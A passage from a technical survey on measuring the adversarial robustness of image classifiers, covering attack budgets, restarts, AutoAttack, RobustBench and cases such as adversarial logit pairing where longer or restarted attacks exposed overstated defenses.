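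Among the top five entries whose goal was to cause any wrong label, four took between 421 and 497 seconds per batch, which suggests that their teams had tuned them to the time limit. The other took only 76 seconds and came fourth, with a score of 0.769 against the winner's 0.782 (a score of 1 would have meant fooling every defense on every image). More time was of limited help, partly because the attackers could not see the defenses. They had to attack their own networks and hope that the resulting images would also fool other people's, and too many steps can fit an image too closely to the network used to make it. The winning team ran only ten steps but combined eight networks at each step, so its attack would have met a cap of ten steps but not a cap of 250 seconds per batch.

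Even when attacks were limited to five seconds per image, average accuracy could make a defense look much safer than it was. The winning defense correctly classified about 95% of the altered images on average, but only 11.8% of those from the attack that was most effective against it. No defense exceeded 53.6% accuracy against its most effective attack. Worst-case accuracy is the relevant measure because a claim of security against five-second attackers has to hold against the best five-second attack.

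Later contests also limited running time. *CAAD 2018* (2018) again allowed 500 seconds for 100 images, on an Nvidia Tesla K80 processor. According to its rules, the cap on pixel changes was meant to keep them invisible, and the cap on time to keep the attack practical to run. The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) used the same processor but allowed 900 seconds for ten images, or 90 seconds each, which is 18 times the CAAD allowance per image. It also limited attackers to 1,000 queries per image.

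These contests show that a bounded threat model can work in practice. The organisers stated the limit and the hardware in advance, and teams could compete to find the best attack within that limit. A designer who runs 20 steps of PGD on their own network has set a limit but probably hasn't found the best attack within it, because PGD stopped early is rarely the best use of a small budget. Hou and colleagues noticed that many layers of a network produce almost the same output from one step to the next. Their attack recomputes a layer only when its input has changed by more than a set threshold, and otherwise reuses the previous output. With the same amount of computation, it reduced accuracy more than ordinary PGD did on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, and its advantage was largest when the budget was small.

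### How far the comparison with encryption goes

Encryption is the best precedent for bounding an attacker's computation. NIST, the US standards agency, measures the strength of a cryptographic system in bits. A system has n bits of strength if breaking it takes about 2ⁿ operations. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient.

Going from 20 steps to 1,000 multiplies an attacker's work by 50, an increase of 5.6 bits. The table expresses in bits the work done by some of the searches in this debate, counting each gradient as one operation.

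| Search | Operations | Strength in bits |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 4.3 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps from each of ten starts | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Gradient descent, one million steps | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| Breaking an 80-bit system | about 10²⁴ | 80 |
| Breaking a 128-bit system | about 3 × 10³⁸ | 128 |

This comparison slightly understates the work of attacking a network, because computing a gradient takes many basic operations. If each gradient took ten billion of them, every search in the first four rows would be 33 bits larger. The million-step attack would then be 53 bits, and 80 bits would still be over 100 million times as much work.

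The size of the gap between the attacker's work and the user's matters less than how it grows. A cipher's designers can lengthen the key, and each added bit ideally doubles the attacker's work while hardly slowing down users. Lengthening the key from 80 bits to 128 multiplies the attacker's work by about 280 trillion.

A larger network doesn't have this effect, because it increases the computation needed for every prediction as well as every gradient. Hou and colleagues estimate that each step of an attack takes roughly as much computation as two predictions, so 1,000 steps take about as much as classifying 2,000 ordinary images, whatever the size of the network. A company that classifies millions of images a day can't expect a larger network to make an attack too expensive when the attacker needs only enough computation to classify 2,000.

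A defense would need a setting k, analogous to a key length, that its designers could increase. The defender's computation would have to grow slowly with k, and accuracy on ordinary images would have to stay acceptable. The computation required by the best possible attack would have to grow exponentially, for example by doubling each time k increased by one. Slowing PGD alone would not be enough, because attackers will use another attack.

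Randomness does not necessarily supply such a setting, even though a defense's possible random patterns resemble a cipher's possible keys. Athalye and colleagues needed only a sample of the patterns to break the defense that randomly resizes and pads each image.

An attacker searching for an adversarial example gets feedback on partial progress. With a good cipher, a key that is wrong by one bit gives a result as useless as any other wrong key, so the attacker can't work towards the right one. A classifier's loss, however, usually rises a little as an image gets closer to being misclassified, and that is enough for PGD. To resist search as a cipher does, a defense would have to remove this feedback from every method of attack. Gradient masking removes it from one method but often leaves it available to others.

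A defense could still rely on limits to the attacker's computation. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* describes a learning task for which an efficient attacker would have to break standard cryptography. However, this result doesn't give ordinary image classifiers an equivalent of key length, which would set how much computation an attack requires.

Cryptographic strength is not permanent either, so NIST plans for moves to stronger keys and algorithms in case someone breaks an algorithm or more powerful computing becomes available. But a cipher has much more room for error than a defense that only makes attacks take more steps. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) presents an attack that closely matches AutoAttack's results with about 11 times fewer forward passes and six times fewer backward passes. An 11-fold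 saving is equivalent to about 3.5 bits, which would make little difference to a 128-bit cipher. The same saving would remove most of the fifty-fold margin of a defense whose only protection was that attackers needed 1,000 steps instead of 20.

### Why limit the change and not the time?

Supporters of a bound can still object that the unbounded view is arbitrary. It limits the change to each pixel value to 8/255, which real attackers need not obey, but sets no limit on time, even though every real attacker has a finite amount of it. *CAAD 2018* limited both pixel changes and time, as do Sheatsley and colleagues when θ is above zero.

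Part of the reply is that the perturbation budget, unlike the length of a search, helps decide which answers are wrong. A perturbation limit is also easier for others to check than a time limit. Anyone with the original image can measure how far an altered copy is from it, and the result will be the same in ten years. The altered copy doesn't show how long the search took or how much of the work the attacker had done beforehand. The same search may also exceed a time limit on today's processor but fall within it on next year's.

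This reply gives a reason to treat the two limits differently, but a limit on time can still be useful. Someone protecting a real system cares both whether an answer is wrong and whether an attacker will manage to provoke it. A bank could sensibly tolerate an adversarial example that costs $1 million to find if exploiting it would gain the attacker only $100.

A bound on computation is therefore most convincing when something outside the experiment sets it, such as a frame rate, or the cost of the attack compared with what the attacker stands to gain. The 20 steps in a typical test have no such basis. Even when a bound is well founded, a claim of robustness covers only the attackers that the bound describes. For example, a designer could honestly claim that a Pong program resists anyone who starts computing when a frame appears and has 0.0163 seconds to finish. That claim could still be true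 if the program lost 21–0 to an attacker who had spent 36 seconds preparing the day before.

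## The case for a standard testing budget

Most image classifiers in research papers have no frame rate or price at stake that a tester could use to decide when to stop attacking. Testers can instead leave computation out of the threat model and agree on how much searching makes an adequate test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) take this approach in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defenses that they want to be as accurate as a reasonable amount of computation allows.

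The agreed amount sets how much testing designers must do to support a claim, but the claim still covers longer attacks. If a longer attack later pushes accuracy below the claimed figure, the claim was false, just as it would be on the unbounded view. But the designers tested as thoroughly as their colleagues expected, and nobody can accuse them of picking a short attack to get a good score.

### When an attack has run long enough

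Carlini and colleagues wrote practical rules for deciding when to stop an attack, rather than setting a fixed number of steps. The tester plots the attack's success rate against the number of steps, on at least a few images, and adds steps until the curve levels off. A simpler check is to double the number of steps. If accuracy is 52% after 100 steps and still 52% after 200, 100 was probably enough. If it falls to 47% after 200, the tester tries 400. Doubling from 100 to 1,600 takes 3,100 steps in total, less than twice as many as the last run alone.

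"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" says that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet should level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, given a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a step size of one brightness level. It also recommends trying random starting points near the original image at least once to see whether the result changes. Earlier researchers had found that ten or more starts worked well.

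These rules adjust the length of the test to the network, but an attack can also stop improving because it is stuck. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a CIFAR-10 defense by Atzmon and colleagues. They attacked it with seven versions of PGD, each using 100 steps from five starts. Every version left accuracy at exactly 78.94%, down from 81.30% on unaltered images. The network's scores were so large that nearly all the gradients rounded to zero, so doubling the steps would have changed little. With a different loss function and the same number of steps and starts, all seven versions lowered accuracy to between 40% and 43%.

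A tester who relied on the doubling test alone would have accepted a figure almost twice as high as it should have been. This is why Carlini and colleagues also want testers to try different kinds of attack, including some that use no gradients.

### The worst case for each image

A tester who runs several attacks has to combine the results. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each image and only then averaging over the images:

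$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\min_{a}\;f(a(x))\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \min_{a}\;\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;f(a(x))$$

Here a(x) is the altered image that attack a produces from x, and f is 1 if the network still classifies that image correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another on images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 60%, so the formula on the right gives 60%. Together they succeed on 70 images, so the formula on the left gives 30%. The lower figure is the better estimate of robust accuracy, because a single successful attack on an image shows that the network is not robust there.

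In practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. Their method has another advantage, though. It gives each defense one number, so nobody has to puzzle over a report that defense A did better against one attack and defense B against another. (The Pareto Ensemble Attack, which Sheatsley and colleagues used for ranking, picks the best attack for a whole dataset at each budget and so misses any gain from combining attacks image by image.)

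### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein thought that general advice was not enough, because even designers who tried to follow the rules of Carlini and colleagues sometimes overestimated robustness. They wanted a test that anyone could run without adjusting it to the defense. AutoAttack combines four attacks:

1. APGD, their version of PGD, with the usual cross-entropy loss: one run of 100 steps.
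2. APGD with a new loss: nine runs of 100 steps, each pushing the image towards a different one of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label: nine runs of 100 steps, again with one wrong class per run.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients: one run of 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break. An image that none of them breaks goes through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries, so the test uses fewer gradients than PGD with ten starts of 1,000 steps each.

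APGD removes the need to choose a step size. With a budget of 8 brightness levels, the first steps have size 16, enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, the program checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far. The search therefore begins with large jumps around the allowed range and ends with small adjustments near the best image.

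APGD spaces its checks according to the total number of steps. A 1,000-step run uses large step sizes for longer than a shorter run, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. The doubling test therefore requires a new run with the larger total rather than extra steps added to a finished run.

The new loss deals with the problem in the defense by Atzmon and colleagues. Cross-entropy depends on the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When this is extremely close to 1, the gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 never changes its answers, but it can cause this failure. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio or DLR, avoids the problem by dividing one gap between scores by another:

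$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{w-c}{s_1-s_3}$$

Here c is the score of the correct class, w is the highest score of any wrong class, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If "cat" is correct and the top scores are 10 for "cat", 7 for "dog" and 4 for "deer", the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 gives the same loss. The loss is positive only when the network gives a wrong answer. The nine-run attack uses a variant that measures the gap between the correct class's score and that of a chosen wrong class.

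### Better attacks or more computation?

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without randomness, it gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

The exception shows how little extra computation can achieve. Its designers used 200 steps from each of 180 starts, or 36,000 steps per image, which is about 19 times as many gradient steps as AutoAttack takes. They reported an accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack.

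Their results also make it possible to separate the effect of more computation from that of a better attack. The table covers five CIFAR-10 defenses with nearly equal perturbation budgets of 8/255 or 0.031: adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues), level-set control (Atzmon and colleagues), bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang), a replacement for the usual training loss (Pang and colleagues), and k-winners-take-all (Xiao and colleagues). The three middle columns all give results for APGD with 100 steps per start.

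| Defense | Reported accuracy | Cross-entropy, one start | Cross-entropy, five starts | DLR, five starts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.56% | 46.03% | 44.04% |
| Level-set control | 43.17% | 79.67% | 78.94% | 44.50% | 40.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 67.77% | 36.58% | 26.93% |
| Replacement training loss | 31.4% | 89.48% | 85.58% | 0.49% | 0.00% |
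| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.38% | 31.27% | 18.50% |

Running the same attack from five starts instead of one takes five times the computation. The extra starts lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for adversarial training and by 1.9 points for bilateral adversarial training. Changing the loss while keeping five starts lowered accuracy by another 31 points for bilateral adversarial training and by another 85 for the defense by Pang and colleagues, but it made the attack slightly weaker against ordinary adversarial training. Unlike most of the other defenses, k-winners-take-all lost more accuracy from the extra starts (7.6 points) than from the new loss (1.1 points).

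Averages over 43 models trained against L∞ changes show a similar pattern. Each attack ran for 100 steps from each of five starts. PGD with its best fixed step size left average accuracy at 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR, while APGD left it at 54.00% and 48.53%. The automatic step size therefore lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, and switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 4.4 to 5.5. Standardizing only the number of steps would have missed most of this improvement, so a standard test has to specify the attacks as well.

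### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues chose AutoAttack for their leaderboard because it needs no tuning, includes attacks with and without gradients, and had lowered the reported accuracy of almost every model. They run it themselves so that designers cannot choose favourable settings. They have said they will replace it if another attack that also needs no tuning does consistently better on many models with a similar amount of computation.

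The leaderboard excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that make random choices, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for every prediction. According to Croce and colleagues, these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and no standard attack worked reliably on them. The agreed budget therefore covers only some defenses. The randomised defenses that needed repeated gradient samples, for example, still require an attack designed for each case.

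For the models it does cover, the leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each one. The model that led the CIFAR-10 ranking when the leaderboard's creators described the site scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in its designers' own tests, which added another attack. This small difference suggests the standard test was nearly enough for this model.

The standard budget was too small for k-winners-take-all. It gave an accuracy of 18.50%, far below the reported 52.4%, but Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, a sign of gradient masking. Croce and colleagues therefore ran Square Attack from 30 starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, and the leaderboard marks such models as needing further tests.

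*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that AutoAttack, at 8/255, alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them, so it would rarely succeed against a system that had one. Other attacks did better than AutoAttack against a simple defense that used a detector. This is a good reason not to treat AutoAttack as a model of a real attacker, who would also try to fool the detector. It doesn't make the leaderboard's figures wrong, because they concern the classifier alone, and the images are within the stated perturbation budget even if a detector would catch them.

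### Rankings that change with the number of steps

A shared test matters most when people compare defenses. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 models and plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and against the number of steps or queries. They found that changing either one can change which of two defenses does better under the same attack. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, did better than standard adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.05 but worse with 0.15.

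The number of steps can have the same effect. Suppose that going from 20 steps to 1,000 lowers one defense's accuracy under attack from 55% to 50% and another's from 60% to 35%. The second defense ranks higher at 20 steps but lower at 1,000, so if everyone agreed on 20 steps, the published rankings would be consistent but wrong. The agreed budget should therefore lie beyond the point where the accuracy curves level off, or testers should publish the whole curve, as Dong and colleagues recommend.

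They also use the curve to measure how much work an attack takes. If an attack needs 100 steps to reduce one defense's accuracy to zero and ten steps to do the same to another, they call the first defense more resistant to that attack, although both have a worst-case accuracy of zero. Athalye and colleagues would give no credit for the extra 90 steps. Someone who favours a standard budget can report those steps as information about how much computation the attack needs and still score both defenses at zero.

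Such a curve describes only one attack. Dong and colleagues tested a randomised defense, random self-ensemble, against NES, an attack that estimates gradients from up to 20,000 queries. The defense kept 79.7% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for ordinary adversarial training. Against a gradient attack of only 20 steps, it did worse than adversarial training, with 23.5% accuracy compared with 48.3%. A tester who saw only the first result might have concluded that the randomised defense was safer even against a very long search.

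### An adjustable budget

AutoAttack has one standard testing budget, while *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) offers a choice of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Each forward pass and each backward pass counts as one query, so 12,000 queries allow about 6,000 steps of PGD. Its attacks look for the smallest change that fools the network, so a single test gives the accuracy at every perturbation budget.

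To build these tests, the researchers ran a pool of attacks on 17 defended networks, allowing each run up to 1,000 queries. They took the smallest successful change to each image from the whole pool and called the resulting curve the attack frontier. A program then assembled an ensemble that used fewer queries than the pool. It started with no attacks and, at each stage, gave more queries to the attack that brought the ensemble closest to the frontier per added query. The 8,000-query test contains everything in the 4,000-query test, so a tester can begin with the smaller one and continue if necessary.

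The measure of closeness compares areas under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size:

$$\mathrm{AOI}=\frac{R-A}{R-A^{*}}$$

R is the area if no attack ever succeeded, A is the area under the ensemble's curve, and A* is the area under the frontier. A stronger attack leaves a smaller area. With R = 10, A* = 4 and A = 4.3, the ensemble scores (10 − 4.3)/(10 − 4), or 95%. A score of 100% would mean the ensemble matched the whole pool, although attacks outside the pool might still do better.

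On 13 held-out networks, tripling the query budget from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average L∞ score only from 99.29% to 99.57%. For one strong CIFAR-10 model, all three test sizes gave 66.7% accuracy at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, and AutoAttack gave 66.5% with an average of 6,558 queries per image. Across the 13 networks, AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points at the usual L∞ perturbation budgets. At the usual L2 budgets, the new ensembles matched or beat it on all 13, even with 4,000 queries.

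New random starts took 1,800 of the 4,000 queries in the smallest L∞ test and 8,700 of the 12,000 in the largest, so most of the additional queries went to them. No run could exceed 1,000 queries, or 500 steps, so this doesn't show that more starts are better than much longer runs. The stated budgets also leave out the work of running the whole pool on the 17 networks beforehand.

Having several budget sizes can save work. *Adversarial Frontiers* describes a designer comparing a new defense with an established one that has already faced the 12,000-query test. If the new defense does worse at every perturbation size after only 4,000 queries, the designer can reject it, because further attacks can only lower its accuracy. One model in the pool had 36.0% accuracy at 8/255 after 4,000 queries, while the established defense had 66.7% after 12,000. The reasoning is sound as long as the 12,000-query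 test is the agreed standard. A stronger attack might later lower the established defense's accuracy too, and could reverse the ranking.

### Defenses tuned to the test

Designers can adapt to a known test, even without meaning to cheat. A team that tries twenty ideas and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score may have picked the idea that AutoAttack is worst at attacking. Before AutoAttack existed, Carlini and colleagues warned that researchers had developed existing attacks and their default settings against existing defenses, so there was a good chance that those attacks would work badly on a new one. They therefore put little value on any test that does not adapt the attack to the defense. They included their own checklist in this, because a defense could pass every item on it and still be completely ineffective.

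Croce and Hein agree that AutoAttack is not definitive, and present it as the minimum test for every new defense. Relying entirely on tailored attacks has not worked well in practice either. Croce and colleagues cite a study by Tramèr and colleagues, who broke many defenses that their designers had already tested with tailored attacks. An earlier website, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to submit attacks, and too few did. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that for every ten papers proposing defenses, only one re-examined old ones. Without a standard test, most defenses would therefore get no independent test.

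This is a convincing case for a minimum, and RobustBench's column of lowest known accuracies lets outsiders record the results of stronger attacks. RobustBench's automatic warning is less of a safeguard because it depends on Square Attack doing better than the gradient attacks, so a defense that defeated both would not trigger it. The results on the 13 networks in *Adversarial Frontiers* are not conclusive either. The networks were new to the program that chose the attacks, but their designers had not been trying to beat its ensembles. Every attack in the program's pool also relies on gradients, so a defense that hides gradients could score high at both 4,000 and 12,000 queries.

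## Whether more steps and restarts change the result

Running an attack for longer barely changes the measured accuracy of some networks but reduces that of others to near zero. In the best-known case, from 2018, a defense that had set a record on ImageNet lost almost all its accuracy when attacked with ordinary PGD using more steps.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A network gives each class a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Adversarial training teaches a network that a photograph of a cat and its attacked copy both belong to the class "cat", but not that they are two versions of the same picture. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty for any difference between the two sets of logits. For a batch of m images, their training method minimises

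$$J+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}d\big(f(x_i),f(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

Here J is the usual adversarial-training loss, and f(xᵢ) and f(x̃ᵢ) are the lists of logits for an original image and its attacked copy. The function d measures the distance between the lists, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the logits for "cat", "dog" and "deer" are 8, 3 and 1 for the original image, and 5, 6 and 1 for the attacked copy. The squared distance is 9 + 9 + 0 = 18, and training pushes it towards zero.

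With a perturbation budget of 16/255 on ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy for their defense, against 3.9% for their own adversarial training and 0.7% for an ordinary network. They used targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular wrong label, because ImageNet has many classes that are hard to tell apart, such as similar breeds of dog. They tried eight kinds of attack and reported the lowest accuracy. But no attack ran for more than ten steps, and each step moved a brightness value by at most 2 levels, so an attack could move a value by at most 20 levels in total, while the allowed range is 32 levels wide.

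Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. The evaluation code that came with the network ran 20 steps by default, and increasing this to 100 lowered accuracy markedly. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave 98.6% of the images the wrong label that the attack targeted. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

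Plots of the loss around individual images help explain the result. Logit pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to the original image and made the surrounding surface bumpier, so gradient descent took longer to leave that region. On nearly every image, the attack needed more steps against the defended network than against an ordinary one. At the full budget, though, both networks had roughly 0% accuracy, so the defense had made the search longer without removing the adversarial examples.

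Kannan and colleagues limited the perturbation size and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the network. They set no limit on computation, so a 1,000-step attack was within their threat model. They also warned that they had no proof of robustness and that someone might develop a successful attack, but that warning didn't restrict the 27.9% claim to ten-step attackers.

The original team accepted the result in private correspondence with Engstrom and colleagues, but said that the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models. The 27.9% belonged to a network design called InceptionV3, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. (The original paper gave 30.2% for one residual network.) The 0.6% therefore shows that the released network was not robust, but doesn't measure the network that scored 27.9%. Nobody outside the team could test that network, however,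 and its score still came from attacks of at most ten steps.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found the same weakness in a second released network, which Kannan and colleagues had adapted to Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The network kept 31.8% accuracy against a ten-step targeted attack. With 400 steps of twice the size, accuracy fell to 10.0%, and with 100 restarts it fell to 3.6%.

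### Two million gradient steps per image

Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two defenses that need much less computation than adversarial training. Adversarial training with a k-step attack multiplies training time by roughly k, and their ImageNet networks took about six days to train on 53 machines. The first defense, clean logit pairing, needs no attacks during training. It takes random pairs of unaltered images, usually from different classes, and penalises differences between their logits. They had included it only to see which part of their main method mattered, and they did not expect its high scores. They suspected that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing. On MNIST, logit squeezing scored 86.4% under a 40-step attack, not far below the 93.2% of adversarial training.

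Mosbach and colleagues trained their own versions of both because nobody had released any, and attacked them on 1,000 MNIST images with a budget of 76.5 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives accuracy under PGD.

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, one start | 200 steps of 50, one start | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
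| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The first change, from 40 steps to 200, also made each step nearly 20 times larger, so the table doesn't show how much of the fall from 70.6% to 39.0% came from the extra steps. The original settings were poor in any case, because forty steps of 2.55 cover only 102 levels of a 153-level range, whereas four steps of 50 can cross it. Mosbach and colleagues chose the new settings by trying many combinations of step size and step count.

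The second change increased only the number of starts, and it lowered logit squeezing's accuracy by another 34 points. Adversarial training lost only 4.7 points to the same increase. An image that survives all 10,000 runs of 200 steps has been attacked with 2 million gradient steps, 50,000 times as many as in the default attack.

The extra computation helped because it was used to try new starting points. Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient by evaluating the network at random nearby points. They ran it from a single start for 200 steps with 8,192 samples per step, or about 1.6 million samples per image. Logit squeezing kept 54.1% accuracy under this attack, well above the 39.0% it kept under one run of PGD with 200 gradients.

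On CIFAR-10, a longer attack reversed the ranking of two defenses. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual, logit squeezing kept 27.0% accuracy against a ten-step attack and adversarial training kept 16.0%. Against 400 steps, each twice as large, logit squeezing kept 7.0% and adversarial training 7.6%. After 100 restarts, the figures were 1.7% and 6.7%.

Adversarial logit pairing itself did better. On CIFAR-10, it kept 10.7% accuracy against the strongest attack even when the network learned its labels only from unaltered images, compared with 7.3% for the best network that used adversarial training alone. On MNIST, the best version beat the best adversarially trained network by 1.7 percentage points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether these gains were real or whether the bumpier loss surface was still preventing their attack from finding adversarial examples. Even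 if real, the gains were far smaller than the original paper had suggested.

### Why rare successes need many restarts

Suppose that one run of PGD from a random start has a chance p of breaking a particular image. This p is the share of allowed starting points from which the attack ends at an adversarial example. The chance that at least one of r independent runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^r$$

If p is 0.0001, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 0.01% with one run, 1.0% with 100 runs and 63.2% with 10,000 runs. An attacker needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of success.

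A restart test can mislead. If every image had an adversarial example that each start found with probability 0.0001, going from one start to 100 would lower the network's accuracy by about one percentage point, and most testers would conclude that further restarts were pointless. Going from 100 to 10,000 would lower it by another 62 points.

Some of the images Mosbach and colleagues tested behaved this way. They recorded the attack's final loss from 10,000 starts on single images, using the MNIST network with clean logit pairing, and compared it with a threshold of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. A loss above this threshold means that the network gives the correct class a probability below 0.1. The other nine classes then share more than 0.9, so at least one is more probable than the correct class and the network misclassifies the image. For some images, the attack passed the threshold from only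 a few starts. Mądry and colleagues had seen no such outliers on their networks.

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) defended logit squeezing partly with a restart test, in which a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy stopped falling at nine restarts. There can't have been a large group of images on which, say, one run in ten succeeds, because nine runs would have broken most of them. But there could still have been many on which one run in 10,000 succeeds, since going from one run to nine would expose fewer than one in a thousand of those. Mosbach and colleagues attacked other networks, so their result doesn't prove that this one would have collapsed too, but nine restarts were too few to show that it wouldn't.

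Restarts also don't help when p is zero. If the step size is so small that no starting point leads to an adversarial example, the tester learns no more from 10,000 failed restarts than from one. A tester therefore has to get the other settings right first, as Mosbach and colleagues did by searching over step sizes.

Adversarially trained networks usually lose much less accuracy to restarts, though the loss is not always negligible. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on a downsampled version of ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, it kept 57.4% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD and 57.2% against 100 steps. They also reported an outside test by Marius Mosbach, who used 100 steps with 1,000 random restarts on 1,000 of the test images and found 52.9% accuracy.

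The outside test used up to 100,000 gradient steps per image, 5,000 times as many as the original test, and measured the network's accuracy as about 4.5 points lower. Part of that difference may come from the choice of images, because an accuracy measured on 1,000 images can easily be off by 3 points in either direction, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The main claim still holds, because the network's 52.9% is 7.1 points above the older network's score against a much weaker attack.

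Accuracy barely changed with more steps but fell with more restarts. A tester who followed the usual advice to add steps until accuracy levels off would have stopped at 57.2% and missed the further drop. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers commonly tested with many steps but did not yet commonly use random restarts.

### Training against a single step

A few extra steps can reveal a defense's weakness. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tried to make adversarial training practical on ImageNet by attacking each training image with one gradient step towards the class that the network considered least likely. When this attack could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, the trained network kept 73.9% accuracy, close to its 77.6% on unaltered images.

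They then repeated the attack in steps of one level, up to 20 times, and accuracy fell to 1.5%. An ordinary network scored 0.7% under the same attack, so the training had given almost no protection against it. With a budget of 2 levels, their rule for choosing the number of steps gives only two or three, which lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 29.1%.

Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained with another one-step attack, which used the correct label to compute its gradient, could be more accurate on attacked images than on the originals. A single step changes an image so predictably that the network can learn to recognise the change and work out the label from it. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose changes are more varied.

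Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained the larger failure. Training against a one-step attack rewards a network for having a low loss on the images that this attack produces. A network can achieve that by becoming robust, or by making the attack work badly:

$$L(f(x_{\text{one step}}),y)\ \ll\ \max_{D(x,x')\le\varepsilon}L(f(x'),y)$$

The left side is the loss that the one-step attack reaches, and the right side is the worst loss within the budget. When the left side is much smaller, the training loss looks good even though damaging images exist nearby.

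To see which had happened, Tramèr and colleagues compared the one-step attack with an iterative one on 1,000 images. On an ordinary network, the loss from the one-step attack was 19% of the highest loss that the iterative attack found. On the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained, it was 7%. The gradients in that network were larger than in the ordinary one, with an average size of 0.17 instead of 0.10, but the loss surface curved so sharply near each image that the gradients pointed in unhelpful directions.

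An attacker could get around this without taking more steps. One-step attacks computed directly on the defended network made it misclassify 26.6% of images. When Tramèr and colleagues computed the same kind of attack on a different, undefended network and tested the altered images on the defended one, it misclassified 36.3%. Attacking a network through a substitute should be harder than attacking it directly, so the higher error rate is a clear sign of gradient masking.

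*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) found that one-step adversarial training can work if each training attack starts from a random point. The test attack on CIFAR-10 took 50 steps from each of ten starts, at a budget of 8/255. A network whose training attacks began at the original image scored 0.00%. Random starts raised this to 44.01%, and a slightly larger step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0.00%. Seven-step adversarial training with similar speed-ups reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

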